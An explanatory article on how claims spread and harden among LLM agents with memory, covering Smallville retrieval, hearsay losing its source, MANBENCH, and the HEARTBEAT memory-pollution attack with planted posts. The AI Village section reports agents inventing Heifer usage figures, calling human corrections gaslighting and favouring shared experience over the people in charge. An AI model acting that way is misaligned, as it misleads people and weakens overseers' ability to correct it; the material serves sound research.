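# Echo effects and shared beliefs among AI agents that remember one another

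## How simulated agents store and recall what others said

A language-model agent is a program that repeatedly sends text to a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) and turns the replies into actions, such as a message, a web search or a step across a map. An agent society simulation runs many of these agents together over many rounds and gives each one a memory and a persona, usually a paragraph describing a character. Researchers use such simulations to study how groups behave and to test online platforms before real people join them. Agents need a memory because the model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the program has to include in each call whatever the agent is supposed to know about earlier events.

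Much of the stored text is conversation. When one agent tells another some news, the program saves it for the listener, and hours later the saved text shapes what the listener tells a third agent. Useful news and errors both spread this way, because no step requires an agent to check a claim. A claim can also return to an agent that started it or has already heard it, and look like confirmation.

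### The memory stream and its retrieval score

The standard example is *Generative Agents* (Park, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023), which simulated 25 agents for two days of game time in Smallville, a village drawn in the style of the video game The Sims. The agents ran on the language model gpt-3.5-turbo. Each began as a paragraph of description, which the software split into the agent's first memories. Verbs such as "remember" and "believe" are shorthand here, and the researchers caution that they do not imply genuine agency.

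Everything an agent perceives goes into its memory stream, a time-stamped list in plain language of what it has observed, heard and concluded. Each record holds a short description, when it was created and when the program last used it. Isabella Rodriguez, who works at the café, might have one record that the refrigerator is empty and another that she and Maria Lopez are talking about a Valentine's Day party. The software adds records without merging them. Park (2024) showed a Stanford class an example stream in *Architecting Generative Agents* where the observation that Giorgio is playing the piano appears three times in a row with the same time stamp.

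The list soon outgrows what a model can read at once, and a summary of all of it produced bland answers in the researchers' trials. So the program performs retrieval: it chooses the few records that the model will see before it next answers or acts. It ranks every record in the stream by one score:

score = α₁ × recency + α₂ × importance + α₃ × relevance

Recency is 0.995 raised to the number of game hours since the program last retrieved the record. Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10 that the language model assigns when the program first saves the record; cleaning up a room got a 2 and asking a crush out on a date got an 8. Relevance measures how close the record's meaning is to the current situation. To compute it, the program converts both texts into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and takes the cosine of the angle between them. It then rescales each of the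 three scores so the lowest value in the stream becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and adds them with all three weights (the α's) set to 1. The top-ranked records that fit go into the model's prompt.

Each retrieval resets the clock in a record's recency term, so recalling a record makes it easier to recall again. With a decay factor of 0.995, a record loses only about 11% of its recency in a day, but rescaling enlarges small differences. Suppose that the stalest record in a stream was last retrieved 48 hours ago and that the program has just retrieved the freshest. A record last retrieved 24 hours ago then has a rescaled recency of about 0.47, compared with about 0.98 if it had been retrieved an hour ago. That one retrieval adds about half a point to a total score that cannot exceed 3. LangChain, a software library for building such programs, offers a retriever with the same rule, and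 *How to use a time-weighted vector store retriever* notes that frequently used records stay "fresh".

No term in the score depends on whether a record is true, who said it, or how many other records repeat it. Most retrieval-based memories still use this scheme, according to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), a survey of agent memory systems. The simulated hosts and guests in *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (2026) store, rate and retrieve their observations in much the same way. The Cognitive Revolution's *Why a16z Built a Town for AI People* traces AI Town, a simulation by programmers at the investment firm a16z and the software company Convex, to the Smallville paper.

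### Reflection and conversation

Agents in Smallville also store their own conclusions. When the importance ratings of an agent's latest events total more than 150, which happened two or three times a game day, the program shows the model the agent's 100 most recent records and asks for the three most salient questions they could answer. It then retrieves records for each question and asks the model for insights that cite their supporting records. It saves each insight in the stream as a reflection, with pointers to those records. Later reflections can build on earlier ones, forming trees with observations as the leaves and increasingly abstract conclusions above them.

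The pointers preserve part of a claim's lineage, the chain of records leading back to its first source. But they point only to records in the same agent's stream, so a claim learned from a neighbour can be traced back only as far as the conversation with that neighbour.

Agents use the same memory system in conversation. When John Lin decides to speak to his son Eddy, the program retrieves John's memories about Eddy, has the model summarize them, and asks it what John would say. Eddy perceives John's remark as an event. The program then retrieves Eddy's memories about John and about the remark, generates a reply, and alternates between the two until one ends the conversation. Both agents perceive the exchange, so each stores it in its own memory stream from its own side. (Programs commonly have the model summarize the finished conversation once for each participant, and a summary may keep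 a claim but omit who made it.) One morning in Smallville, John asks Eddy what he is working on and learns that it is a music composition. Minutes later, after Eddy has left for class, John's wife Mei asks about him and John tells her, so Mei now has a record about Eddy's work that came from John.

### What spread through Smallville

Park's team measured this kind of relay with two pieces of news. At the start, only Sam Moore's memories contained his plan to run for mayor, and only Isabella's contained her plan for a Valentine's Day party. After two game days, the researchers interviewed all 25 agents. Eight (32%) knew of the candidacy and thirteen (52%) knew of the party. Five of the twelve agents Isabella's invitation reached came to the café at the right time.

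The researchers searched the memory stream of every agent that claimed to know the news, and in each case they found the dialogue that had supplied it. They ran a similar check on whether agents knew of one another and judged 6 of 453 answers (1.3%) to be hallucinations. Searching for a matching dialogue is a strong test of whether an agent made something up but a weaker test of accuracy, because a match proves only that somebody told the agent the news. Both pieces of news were true in the town because the researchers had made them true.

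Recall still failed in several ways. Rajiv Patel claimed not to have followed the election closely, although he had heard about Sam's candidacy. Tom Moreno remembered planning to discuss the election with Isabella at her party but did not retrieve the memory of hearing about the party, so he was unsure whether there would be one. Other agents added details. Isabella confirmed that Sam was running but added that he would make an announcement the next day, which they had never discussed. Yuriko Yamamoto said her neighbour Adam Smith had written *The Wealth of Nations*, drawing on the language model's knowledge of the economist with the same name. The agents were also very agreeable. Isabella's guests suggested party events that did not fit her character, such as a Shakespeare reading. She seldom refused, and she later described herself as very interested in literature.

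An embellishment like this becomes hearsay once another agent stores it. In *Cohesive Conversations*, Chu, Chen and Nakayama (2024) looked for such cases in a published one-day log of the town, with 290 dialogues among the 25 agents. In one case, Jennifer Moore tells John that politics does not interest her, and John later tells a third agent, Giorgio, that she is running for mayor. The word "collaboration" spread from a few early conversations until, by the end of the day, all the agents were collaborating with one another. Chu's team had GPT-4 grade every dialogue for factualness, and 24.5% fell below the pass mark of 8 out of 10. The average grade was lower in the last tenth of the log than in the whole log (8.34 against 8.58), and two human annotators graded those late dialogues lower still, at 6.90. These grades are rough, since the annotators agreed only moderately. They are still compatible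 with the clean result of the Smallville interviews, because the interviews concerned two planted facts, while Chu's team graded whatever the agents said.

The same team tried screening each utterance against past dialogues before it entered the conversation, and rewriting it if it looked repetitive, contradictory or invented. The share of failing dialogues fell to 19.0%. The researchers regenerated each dialogue separately without changing the agents' memories, so the figure reflects the quality of single conversations, not how much the screening would have reduced the buildup of errors over the day.

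Park's team had warned of memory hacking, in which a carefully crafted conversation convinces an agent that something happened when it did not. In *Computational Agents Exhibit Believable Humanlike Behavior* (2023), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, Park predicted that the main danger of generative agents would be that disinformation spreads faster because it seems to come from a trusted, humanlike source.

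### Other places where agents meet each other's words

Later simulations often replace the growing list with a short private summary that the model rewrites as events come in. In *Lyfe Agents* (2023), a system built for cheap real-time interaction, the model updated the summary of one agent, Marta, 35 times in a single simulation. Summaries save money and keep the prompt short. But each version replaces the last, so the words an agent first heard may disappear while their gist, right or wrong, carries over.

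*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines a summary of this kind with two other channels, messages from neighbours in a network and a simulated web. In each round an agent receives its neighbours' messages and the top results of a web search, then accepts, rejects or remains uncertain about a claim. The model then writes a new private summary of all this, including the agent's own conclusion. An agent that accepts the claim also publishes an article supporting it. Any other agent can find the article by searching in the next round, however far apart the two are in the network, and the article stays available after its author stops sending messages.

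Publishing that article is an example of write-back, which means storing or publishing text that a model produced from retrieved text. The web is an example of a shared store, a memory, message pool or searchable collection that several agents read and write. A message pool is the simplest kind, a common list of posts in which each agent's remarks immediately become part of what every other agent reads. Some designs check claims before they enter the store, and the decision whether to let a claim in is called admission. Falsehoods can still get through. In tests for *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026), some were admitted because several agents agreed on them.

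Agents may also store records of earlier tasks and what worked, then reuse them on similar tasks. The text they borrow in this case is a procedure. Yu and colleagues describe MemoryGraft, an attack from earlier work that relies on this reuse. An attacker plants false records of success, which the agent retrieves as precedents and imitates from then on.

### The loop

In all of these systems a claim can go through the same five steps.

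1. **Hear.** An agent receives a claim from another agent, in conversation or by reading what the other has posted.
2. **Store.** The program saves the claim, or the model's summary of it, in the agent's memory.
3. **Retrieve.** A later situation resembles the stored record closely enough for the program to put it before the model again.
4. **Restate.** The model writes a message, an article or a reflection that draws on the record.
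5. **Store again.** The restatement enters the memory of whoever hears it, the speaker's own memory, or a shared store, and the cycle can start over from there.

An invented example shows how records of a rumour accumulate. Four agents, Ruth, Omar, Pia and Lars, live in a town like Smallville, and each conversation adds one record to the speaker's memory and one to the listener's. On Tuesday at noon, the baker is at the dentist, and Ruth walks past the bakery and sees the shutters down.

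| Event | The claim as made | Records about the bakery in the town |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth sees the shutters | (none) | 1 |
| Ruth talks to Omar | The bakery was shut at noon; perhaps it is closing down. | 3 |
| Omar talks to Pia | The bakery is probably closing down. | 5 |
| Pia talks to Lars | The bakery is closing down. | 7 |
| Lars talks to Ruth | I hear the bakery is closing for good. | 9 |

Omar brings up the bakery because Pia's remark that she needs bread makes his record relevant. Retrieving the record resets its recency, so it will rank higher the next time somebody mentions food. By Wednesday evening Ruth's stream holds three records about the bakery: what she saw, what she told Omar and what Lars told her. If the program now prompts the model for a reflection by Ruth, the model can write that the bakery is closing and cite all three as evidence, which adds a tenth record to the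 town's total. All three records come from Ruth's one glance at a shutter. The model might infer that Lars's news could be Ruth's own guess repeated back to her, but her records would show this only if Omar, Pia and Lars had each passed on where they heard it.

All four agents have now adopted the claim, meaning they assert it as true after exposure to it. An interviewer who visited the town on Thursday would find that all four agree and that each has a dialogue about the closure in its memory stream. None of them would count as hallucinating under the check that Park's team used.

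### Echo effect, cascade, herding and homogenization

The bakery rumour is an example of an echo effect, in which a claim appears better supported because an agent retrieves restatements of it as if they were new evidence. The term concerns an agent's reasons for a belief, and an echo effect may not change anyone's behaviour. It can occur within a single agent that keeps rereading its own reflections. To detect one, a researcher has to trace the supporting records and find that several come from the same source.

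In an information cascade, agents decide in sequence, and each follows earlier choices regardless of its own information. Suppose that the residents go shopping one at a time and can see where earlier shoppers went. The first two happen to choose the supermarket. The third has just smelled fresh bread outside the bakery, but she assumes the first two knew something and follows them. The fourth sees three people at the supermarket and reasons the same way. This happens without anyone speaking and without any record returning to its author. To identify a cascade, a researcher needs to know the agents' private information, because a line of shoppers who all prefer the supermarket anyway looks the same from outside.

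Herding is when agents move their choices towards those of others. For example, a resident who used to visit the bakery four days in five might go only two days in five after watching her neighbours. Her own taste in bread still influences her choice, whereas in a cascade, the extreme case of herding, it has no influence. An experimenter can measure herding by having the same agent choose both with and without seeing what the others chose.

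Belief homogenization is the loss of variety in what a group's members believe, measured by comparing the spread of opinion across the group at two points in time. Isabella's new taste for literature and the day everyone in Smallville took up collaboration are small instances. Echo effects and cascades can both produce it, but they don't always. Two halves of a town can each repeat their own rumour and end up further apart than they started. Uniform beliefs can also be correct, as the town's beliefs about the bakery would be if the baker came back from the dentist and told everybody.

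## How a report loses its source when it is written to memory

Lars did not mention Pia when he told Ruth that the bakery was closing for good. Suppose he had instead said, "Pia told me the bakery is closing, though I don't know how she knows." If the program saves his exact words, Ruth's memory includes Pia's name and his doubt. But many programs rewrite the text to save space or make it easier to search, and the rewriting can remove both.

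A report can lose its source at several points. A summary of the conversation might read "The bakery is closing," without recording who told Ruth. If Ruth's memory already has a note about the shutters, a program that merges related notes might produce "The bakery had its shutters down on Tuesday because it is closing," which mixes what she saw with what she heard. The model might then cite that note in a reflection and conclude that the town is losing its shops. When the program retrieves any of these notes a week later, the model reads them as statements in Ruth's own memory and cannot tell hearsay from observation.

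### What the rewriting removes

*FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) gives an example from access control. An agent hears that someone said Alice was promoted that morning. The memory system stores "Alice was elevated to administrator status on August 3, 2026," and a later step relies on this note to grant Alice access she never had. The stored note omits the unnamed "someone" and any sign that the news was secondhand.

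Checks for invented content tend to miss a lost source, because the claim itself does appear in the original. Kwon asked the model Claude Haiku 4.5 to judge whether stored memories would mislead a later reader, and it missed 14 of the 20 that a human labeller had flagged. Its explanation for a miss was typically that the memory had kept the core fact.

How often hearsay turns into fact depends on the material. Kwon constructed conversations to contain hearsay, and 11 of the 20 bad memories from them had lost a hedge, an attribution or some other limit on the claim. Only 2 of the 29 bad memories from real business emails had. The other 27 were wrong, invented or inferred. For example, an email asking Lynn and Steve whether logistics could build a report became a memory that Lynn works with Steve in logistics. The paper's author alone labelled all the emails, and a second pass over 40 of them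 matched the first only 70% of the time, so the contrast between the two settings is more reliable than the exact rates.

*Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) compares two collections of naturally occurring agent memories with the history available when the agents wrote them. Nearly 60% of the memories that looked unsupported had support elsewhere in the history, which the agent had failed to cite. But 17–21% of all memories remained unsupported even after the wider search. This can happen when a model combines several supported facts into a stronger claim that the history never established.

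### What agents do with the rewritten claim

Losing a source would matter less if agents treated unsourced claims with caution. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested whether agents keep sources when they write to memory and how they treat unsourced claims when they read from it.

To write the memories, Kwon used mem0 and LangMem, two products that use a language model to turn conversations into standalone facts. Kwon gave both a casual, tentative remark that Alice had been promoted to admin, phrased five ways, and both rewrote every version as a confident statement that she was an admin. A third store, which saved the conversation word for word, kept the tentative phrasing. mem0 removed the hedge in at least 4 of 5 cases with each of four models.

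To test the reading step, Kwon put a false claim about Alice, whose true clearance was only "viewer", directly into the prompt of an access-control agent. The agent could grant a request, deny it or escalate it. Kwon varied the wording of the claim and had five models decide on the same kinds of requests.

| Wording of the false claim | Requests wrongly granted |
|---|---|
| "Alice's clearance is admin" | 81% on all five models |
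| The same, attributed to a user | 79–81% on four models, 47% on Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| The same, with a forged "system of record" as the source | 81% on all five models |
| "Alice is probably an admin" | 0% on two models, 24–40% on three |
| "Rumor has it Alice is an admin" | 0% on four models, 40% on GPT-4o mini |

The mix of requests made 81% the maximum, so in those cases the agent granted everything that the false clearance would have allowed. Naming a source made almost no difference, while tentative wording made a large one. The word "reportedly" was an exception and had almost no effect, since four of the five models granted as many requests with it as they did for the flat statement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the weak evidence in 18 of the 19 explanations that Kwon examined, but still granted the requests.

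When rewriting removes the doubt from a report, an agent becomes more likely to act on the claim. If the rewriting removes the source's name, no one can later work out that two records came from the same person, even if the agent would have ignored the name when deciding.

When the original remark was stored word for word, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped granting the requests, but the other four models granted them as often as before. Asking the rewriting model to preserve the speaker's uncertainty worked better. It cut wrong grants based on hearsay from 45% to 10% without making the agent hesitate over confident statements.

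This can go wrong without anyone lying. In another test, Alice had been an admin, but her access had been revoked in a session the agent never saw. Both products kept the unqualified record that she was an admin, and the agent granted 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. When the correction occurred in the same session, both products updated the record and the agent granted none. These are all small, hand-built scenarios, so they show how the failure works but not how common it is.

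The same problem affects lessons that an agent draws from its own work. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory (2026)* examines tasks that an agent solved in all three attempts without memory but failed with it. An AI judge traced 52% of these failures to something in memory that the agent had followed. In one case, the agent followed a stored rule that contradicted the run it came from, but the rule had no link back to that run. Because the sample includes only failures, it can't show how often memory helps.

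### Similar errors in people

Psychologists call the human version a source-monitoring error, in which someone remembers something but misjudges where it came from. In their 1993 review, *Source Monitoring*, Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay argued that people usually infer a memory's source from features such as its vividness, rather than retrieving a label that names the source, and that they sometimes infer wrongly. In a 2001 experiment on what Henry Roediger and colleagues called the social contagion of memory, participants looked at household scenes and then recalled them with a partner who was secretly working for the researchers. The partner mentioned objects that were not in the scenes, and some participants later recalled having seen them.

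The sleeper effect is a related finding. Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss found in 1951 that readers initially discounted articles attributed to untrustworthy sources, but that four weeks later the difference in persuasiveness between trusted and untrusted sources had largely vanished. One explanation is that people remember a message after they have stopped connecting it with its source. A 2004 meta-analysis by Tarcan Kumkale and Dolores Albarracín found that the effect depends on conditions such as whether people learn the source after reading the message.

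The parallel with agents is loose. A person's memory of the source fades or detaches from the report over time, whereas a program that rewrites the report for storage can delete the source immediately.

### MANBENCH: can a group overwrite what an agent knows?

*When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (Xu, An and colleagues, 2026) introduces MANBENCH, a benchmark that measures how often a group can talk an agent out of a correct answer, and whether the false answer persists when the agent later works from a summary. The benchmark is named after the Mandela effect, a term that comes from the many people who wrongly remembered Nelson Mandela dying in prison in the 1980s.

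MANBENCH has 4,838 multiple-choice questions from 20 tasks in BIG-Bench, a public collection of tests for language models. The tasks range from common misconceptions to identifying languages and recommending films, so "memory" is a loose description of what some of them test. For each question, a language model picked the most tempting wrong answer, and scripted peers then argued for it. The researchers tested 13 models under five conditions:

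- **Baseline.** The agent answers alone.
- **Generic peers, short-term.** The agent reads misleading remarks from peers with no assigned roles and answers immediately.
- **Generic peers, long-term.** The agent summarises its memory of the discussion and its thinking, then answers again with only the summary.
- **Role-playing peers, short-term.** Five peers work together. One proposes the wrong answer, one invents supporting details, one agrees, one claims expertise, and one expresses doubt before coming round.
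- **Role-playing peers, long-term.** The same five peers speak, and the agent again answers from a summary.

The main measure is the reality shift rate, which counts only questions that the agent answered correctly when alone:

reality shift rate = (questions right alone but wrong after the discussion) ÷ (questions right alone)

If a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right alone and the group leads it to get 200 of those wrong, its reality shift rate is 25%. Unlike the plain error rate, this separates the group's influence from the errors the model makes alone. The table gives the rates, in percent, for seven of the models. An asterisk marks a figure that conflicts with the error rate reported in the same paper.

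| Model | Generic, short-term | Generic, long-term | Role-playing, short-term | Role-playing, long-term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27.42 | 2.96 | 31.03 | 1.67* |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 15.45 | 11.34 | 35.21 | 26.56 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 53.26 | 49.40 | 63.67 | 55.63 |
| Llama3.3-70B | 53.34 | 21.53 | 49.13 | 19.75* |
| Qwen3-235B | 66.98 | 47.65 | 68.69 | 56.85* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 60.60 | 43.41 | 47.81 | 13.21* |
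| Llama3.1-8B | 61.69 | 85.13 | 99.47 | 32.10* |

With generic peers, the rate fell after summarising for 12 of the 13 models. The exception was Llama3.1-8B, the weakest model when working alone, whose rate rose from 61.69% to 85.13%. Role-playing peers were more persuasive than generic ones in the short term for nine models. (The paper names DeepSeek-V3.1 as the only exception, but its own table has four.)

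GPT-5's shift rate, the share of its correct answers that the group overturned, appears to fall from 31.03% to 1.67% with role-playing peers, but the paper's error rates are inconsistent with the lower figure. GPT-5 got 17.63% of questions wrong alone. If the group overturned 1.67% of its correct answers, that would add 1.4 percentage points, so its error rate could be no higher than about 19%. The paper reports 39.33%, which would require a shift rate of at least 26%.

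The same calculation fails for 10 of the 13 models in this one condition. The gap is about 16 points for DeepSeek-V3.1 and a fraction of a point for Qwen3-8B. The figures are consistent only for GPT-4o-mini and the two Claude models. In the other three conditions, the two tables are consistent for every model. The appendix contains the prompts, model versions and worked examples, but no explanation or correction of the mismatch.

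The results with generic peers are therefore usable, including GPT-5's fall from 27.42% to 2.96%. With role-playing peers, both tables show all 13 models doing better after summarising, so summarising probably does help. But the size of the improvement is unknown for the ten models with conflicting figures, and GPT-5's 1.67% is unreliable.

**Why summarising usually helped.** Xu and colleagues attribute the decline to memory decay, but nothing in the setup fades with time. The prompts suggest another explanation. Before storing anything, the agent gives its answer and writes down its thinking, which gives it a chance to reconsider. In one worked example, five generic peers argue that humans have three tails. The agent's summary describes this as speculation and adds that humans have none, so the summary protects the right answer. With role-playing peers, the summary of the same question ends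 by calling the case for three tails compelling, and the agent then chooses three. On this reading, the summary preserves whatever verdict the model reached while writing it. (The appendix leaves some doubt about the exact procedure, because the template printed for this step also contains the instructions for writing a misleading remark.)

This may explain why MANBENCH and Kwon's experiments point in different directions. An agent that summarises a discussion about human tails can check the claim against what it learned in training, but it has nothing similar for checking a claim about Alice's promotion. Most news in an agent society is like the claim about Alice.

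In a medical example, the source itself changes. Five peers argue that patients with a rare bone-forming disease usually die of septicemia, and the agent abandons its earlier answer, lung disease. It then writes in its memory that it recalls learning about the condition during its studies in pathology, which never took place. It adds that this view "aligns with" what Mary, John, George, Tom and Tony said. The agent has recorded one set of scripted remarks as both its own education and confirmation from five colleagues.

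The influence of generic peers grew with their number, up to about seven. With role-playing peers, the shift rate peaked at six and then fell, and with nine or more the agent made fewer errors than it did alone. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model treats a large, coordinated group as suspicious. They did not test this directly, but it motivated one of their defences.

### The MANBENCH defences

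Two of the defences are prompts. Cognitive anchoring tells the agent to answer from its own knowledge first, treat what others say as unverified claims, and change its answer only for an exceptionally strong argument. Source scrutiny tells it to check who introduced a claim, who backed it up, and whether the agreement looks coordinated. GPT-4o's shift rate with generic peers in the short term fell from 46.0% to 17.8% with anchoring and to 26.5% with source scrutiny. With role-playing peers, it fell from 56.0% to 17.0% with anchoring and to 25.2% with source scrutiny. On 1,000 medical exam questions, anchoring cut GPT-4o-mini's rate with role-playing peers from 41.97% to 15.41%.

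All these peers were lying, so an agent that ignored everybody would also score well on these tests. The researchers fine-tuned Llama3.1-8B (continued its training) on 1,000 examples of an agent resisting false claims, which cut its short-term rate with role-playing peers from 99.5% to 18.2%. But when the peers argued for the right answer, the model abandoned 38.5% of its own correct answers, more than before training. Adding 1,000 examples of an agent accepting good advice reduced that to 1.1%, while the rate with lying peers rose only slightly, to 21.5%.

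Xu and colleagues report this check for the trained models but not for the prompts, so the prompts could also be making agents reject good information. They report an average reduction of 74.40% across the defences. Anchoring also requires relevant prior knowledge, so it offers little protection against false news about other agents.

### HEARTBEAT: from a background feed to lasting memory

MANBENCH's agents are asked to discuss a question, but a personal assistant can pick up claims without being asked to. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies this in OpenClaw, an open-source framework for assistants that keep memory files and connect to email, messaging and other services. The heartbeat feature wakes the assistant at intervals to check for anything that needs attention. By default, these checks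 run in the same session as the user's conversation, so whatever the assistant reads in the background, usually unseen by the user, becomes part of the context for its next answer.

If the assistant saves some of this material, it will appear in later sessions as part of the assistant's own notes, where it can look like the assistant's own knowledge. Zhang and colleagues call this loss of origin "source laundering". Answers from a web search, by contrast, often come with a reference that the user can inspect.

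The researchers built a private copy of Moltbook, a Reddit-style site for AI agents, and planted misinformation there. They used nine cases:

- **Software.** Three posts recommended versions of real software that contained known security flaws.
- **Finance.** Three posts favoured invented financial services with a hidden weakness over safer invented rivals.
- **References.** Three posts praised academic papers that did not exist.

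None of the posts contained instructions to the agent. Five OpenClaw agents, which all ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 but had different personas, read the posts during heartbeat. They later received a related request, such as one about which software version to install, and an AI judge decided whether each answer followed the misinformation.

In the same-session test, the researchers varied whether a moderator had written the post and whether all the comments agreed with it. Agreement mattered more. The effect dropped sharply if even one comment expressed doubt, but remained substantial when an ordinary user wrote the post. When a moderator wrote the post, all the comments agreed and there was no web search, the misinformation misled the "Bold" persona in 61.1% of cases and the "Skeptical" one in 16.7%.

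In the second study, the agent read a planted post and did unrelated tasks. The researchers then asked it to save its notes, varying the strength of the request, and asked the related question in a new session. The third study repeated this with the planted post among 19 harmless ones in a growing feed. The table gives average percentages without web search.

| Request to save | Saved, one post | Misled later, one post | Saved, 1 post in 20 | Misled later, 1 post in 20 |
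|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Casual hint to jot down anything interesting | 26.7 | 17.8 | 8.9 | 4.4 |
| Polite request to save what it learned | 40.0 | 24.4 | 17.8 | 11.1 |
| Instruction to save everything important | 64.4 | 42.2 | 13.3 | 6.7 |
| Request to review the session and save useful findings | 91.1 | 75.6 | 28.9 | 17.8 |

No request mentioned the planted claim. Giving the agent web search for the final question reduced the highest rate from 75.6% to 42.2% when it had read a single post, and from 17.8% to 11.1% when the post was one of 20. The percentages are consistent with 45 runs per cell, so small differences, such as the dip in the fourth row of the 20-post columns, mean little.

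The study doesn't compare notes that name their source with notes that don't, so it cannot isolate the effect of source laundering. Averaged over the five personas, about 47% of answers followed the misinformation in the same session, when the forum thread was still in context, compared with 75.6% in a fresh session after the strongest save request. The increase is consistent with a saved conclusion being more convincing than the thread it came from. But the request to save useful findings may itself have made the claim seem more credible, and with web search the two figures are about equal (44% and 42%).

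Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only one model family, on a copy of a social network, with save requests that only approximate what users write. They used the version of OpenClaw from 24 January 2026, and developers later proposed removing routine heartbeat turns from the session record. The researchers argue that this change would leave the main risk in place, because background reading and the user's conversation would still share a context.

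### Notes in the AI Village

The AI Village is a long-running project in which agents built on different companies' models pursue shared goals, such as raising money for charity or opening online shops. The group AI Digest runs the project, which has grown from four agents to 27. Christine Kozobarich, an outside observer who followed the daily runs, describes it in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. She stresses that the project is not a controlled experiment. Her essay collects striking incidents, so it can show that a failure happens, but not how often or whether memory was the main cause.

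An agent in the Village decides what to add to its memory file after every 40 actions, and condenses the file when it grows too long. Kozobarich observed that agents often catch their own mistakes within a session, when they can still check their logs. But after several rounds of condensing, a note such as "that issue has been resolved" may remain without the doubts that went with it, and the agent treats the issue as settled.

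In one incident, agents built a website to help people check whether they qualify for benefits, and pitched it to nonprofits. Heifer International sent a polite refusal, which was probably automated. The agents recorded the reply as "social proof" that the site was useful and saved this as an essential point for later outreach. By the end of the campaign, they were telling prospective partners that Heifer's teams were using the tool to verify the eligibility of more than 100 million people and had cut manual screening time by 90%.

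In another incident, agents invented a document and spent a day looking for it. When humans told them that it did not exist, the agents took this as gaslighting. The search and discussions recorded in their logs were real, and the agents treated them as evidence that the document existed. One of the agents later wrote a history of the Village that described the episode as a formative moment, in which the agents chose to trust their shared experience over the people in charge.

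Agents could also misrecord corrections in memory. During a game in which some agents were secret saboteurs, a technical failure led the others to vote out an agent called Claude Code. The next day, an administrator explained that the failure was genuine. The agents acknowledged this but let the vote stand, and one recorded in its memory that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues".

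## Why copies of one claim are counted as separate evidence

By Wednesday evening, Ruth's memory stream held three records about the bakery, all from her one glance at a shutter. On Thursday she runs out of bread, and the program has to choose which records the model will read before it plans her morning.

### How copies fill the prompt

All three bakery records describe the same event in slightly different words, so their relevance scores are nearly equal. Their importance ratings are probably similar too, because the same model rated near-identical text. If one ranks high, the others do too.

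Because the score doesn't account for repetition, all three copies of the rumour can reach the prompt together. Suppose the prompt has room for four records. Three slots go to the rumour and one to a note about the price of bread. Ruth may also have heard the baker complain about his tooth on Monday, which would explain the shutters. That record mentions neither bread nor closing, so it ranks fifth and is left out of the prompt. The copies look like agreement, and they take up space that could have gone to evidence against the rumour.

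Some retrieval methods lower a record's score if it resembles one already chosen. This frees some slots, but similar wording doesn't prove a shared origin. Two residents who each read a notice on the bakery door might describe it in the same words, while a model can restate one resident's guess in almost entirely different words.

### The arithmetic of double counting

Suppose Ruth starts out thinking the bakery is as likely as not to be closing for good, so her odds are 1 to 1, and that a neighbour's report is right 65% of the time. A report of a closure is then 0.65 ÷ 0.35 = 1.86 times as likely if the bakery is closing as if it isn't. Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising beliefs, she multiplies her odds by 1.86 for each independent report.

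| Reports that the bakery is closing | Belief if all are independent | Belief if the others copy the first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.775 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.865 | 0.65 |
| 6 | 0.976 | 0.65 |

A faithful copy adds no evidence because it would exist whether or not the original claim was true. Lars repeats what Pia told him whether or not the bakery is closing, so hearing it from him should not change Ruth's odds. If she counts six copies as six independent reports, she expects to be wrong about 2% of the time, but she would actually be wrong 35% of the time.

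Ruth often cannot know which column applies. If she thinks there is an even chance that three reports are copies, and then sees that they match, her belief should be about 0.70, which is closer to 0.65 than to 0.865. The match makes copying more likely, because copies always match, while three independent neighbours who are each right 65% of the time often disagree.

### Reports that are partly independent

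Many reports are only partly independent. Omar and Pia might each ask the same bakery assistant, who could be mistaken, and each might also mishear the answer. If the assistant is wrong, both neighbours will probably be wrong. But two matching accounts make it less likely that either neighbour misheard, so the second account still adds some evidence.

A formula gives the number of independent sources that k partly dependent ones are worth:

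effective number of sources = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between the errors of any two sources. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same error. To derive the formula, suppose that each source gives a numerical estimate with variance σ², which measures how widely its errors spread. The average of k such estimates has variance σ²[1 + (k − 1)ρ]/k, while the average of n independent estimates has variance σ²/n. Setting the two variances equal and solving for n gives the formula.

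| Number of sources | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.88 | 1.36 | 1 |
| 6 | 6 | 2.40 | 1.50 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.70 | 1.56 | 1 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 3.33 | 1.67 | 1 |

When ρ is above 0, the total cannot exceed 1/ρ, as the bottom row shows. At a correlation of 0.3, a thousand sources provide less evidence than four independent ones.

The formula is exact when errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), every source has the same variance and every pair has the same correlation. It is approximate for yes-or-no claims, such as whether a bakery has closed. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) gives exact values for such claims, using reports that are right 65% of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source are worth 1.70 independent reports at a correlation of 0.3 and 1.27 at 0.6, slightly less than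 the formula gives.

### Data incest

Engineers combining readings from sensor networks ran into double counting and called it data incest. Hamdi and Krishnamurthy (2013), in *Removal of Data Incest in Multi-agent Social Learning in Social Networks*, studied it among people who rate restaurants online. In their example, a diner posts a poor rating. A second diner reads it and posts a poor rating too, partly because of the first. The first diner then takes the second rating as confirmation and posts another poor one, counting her own first opinion twice.

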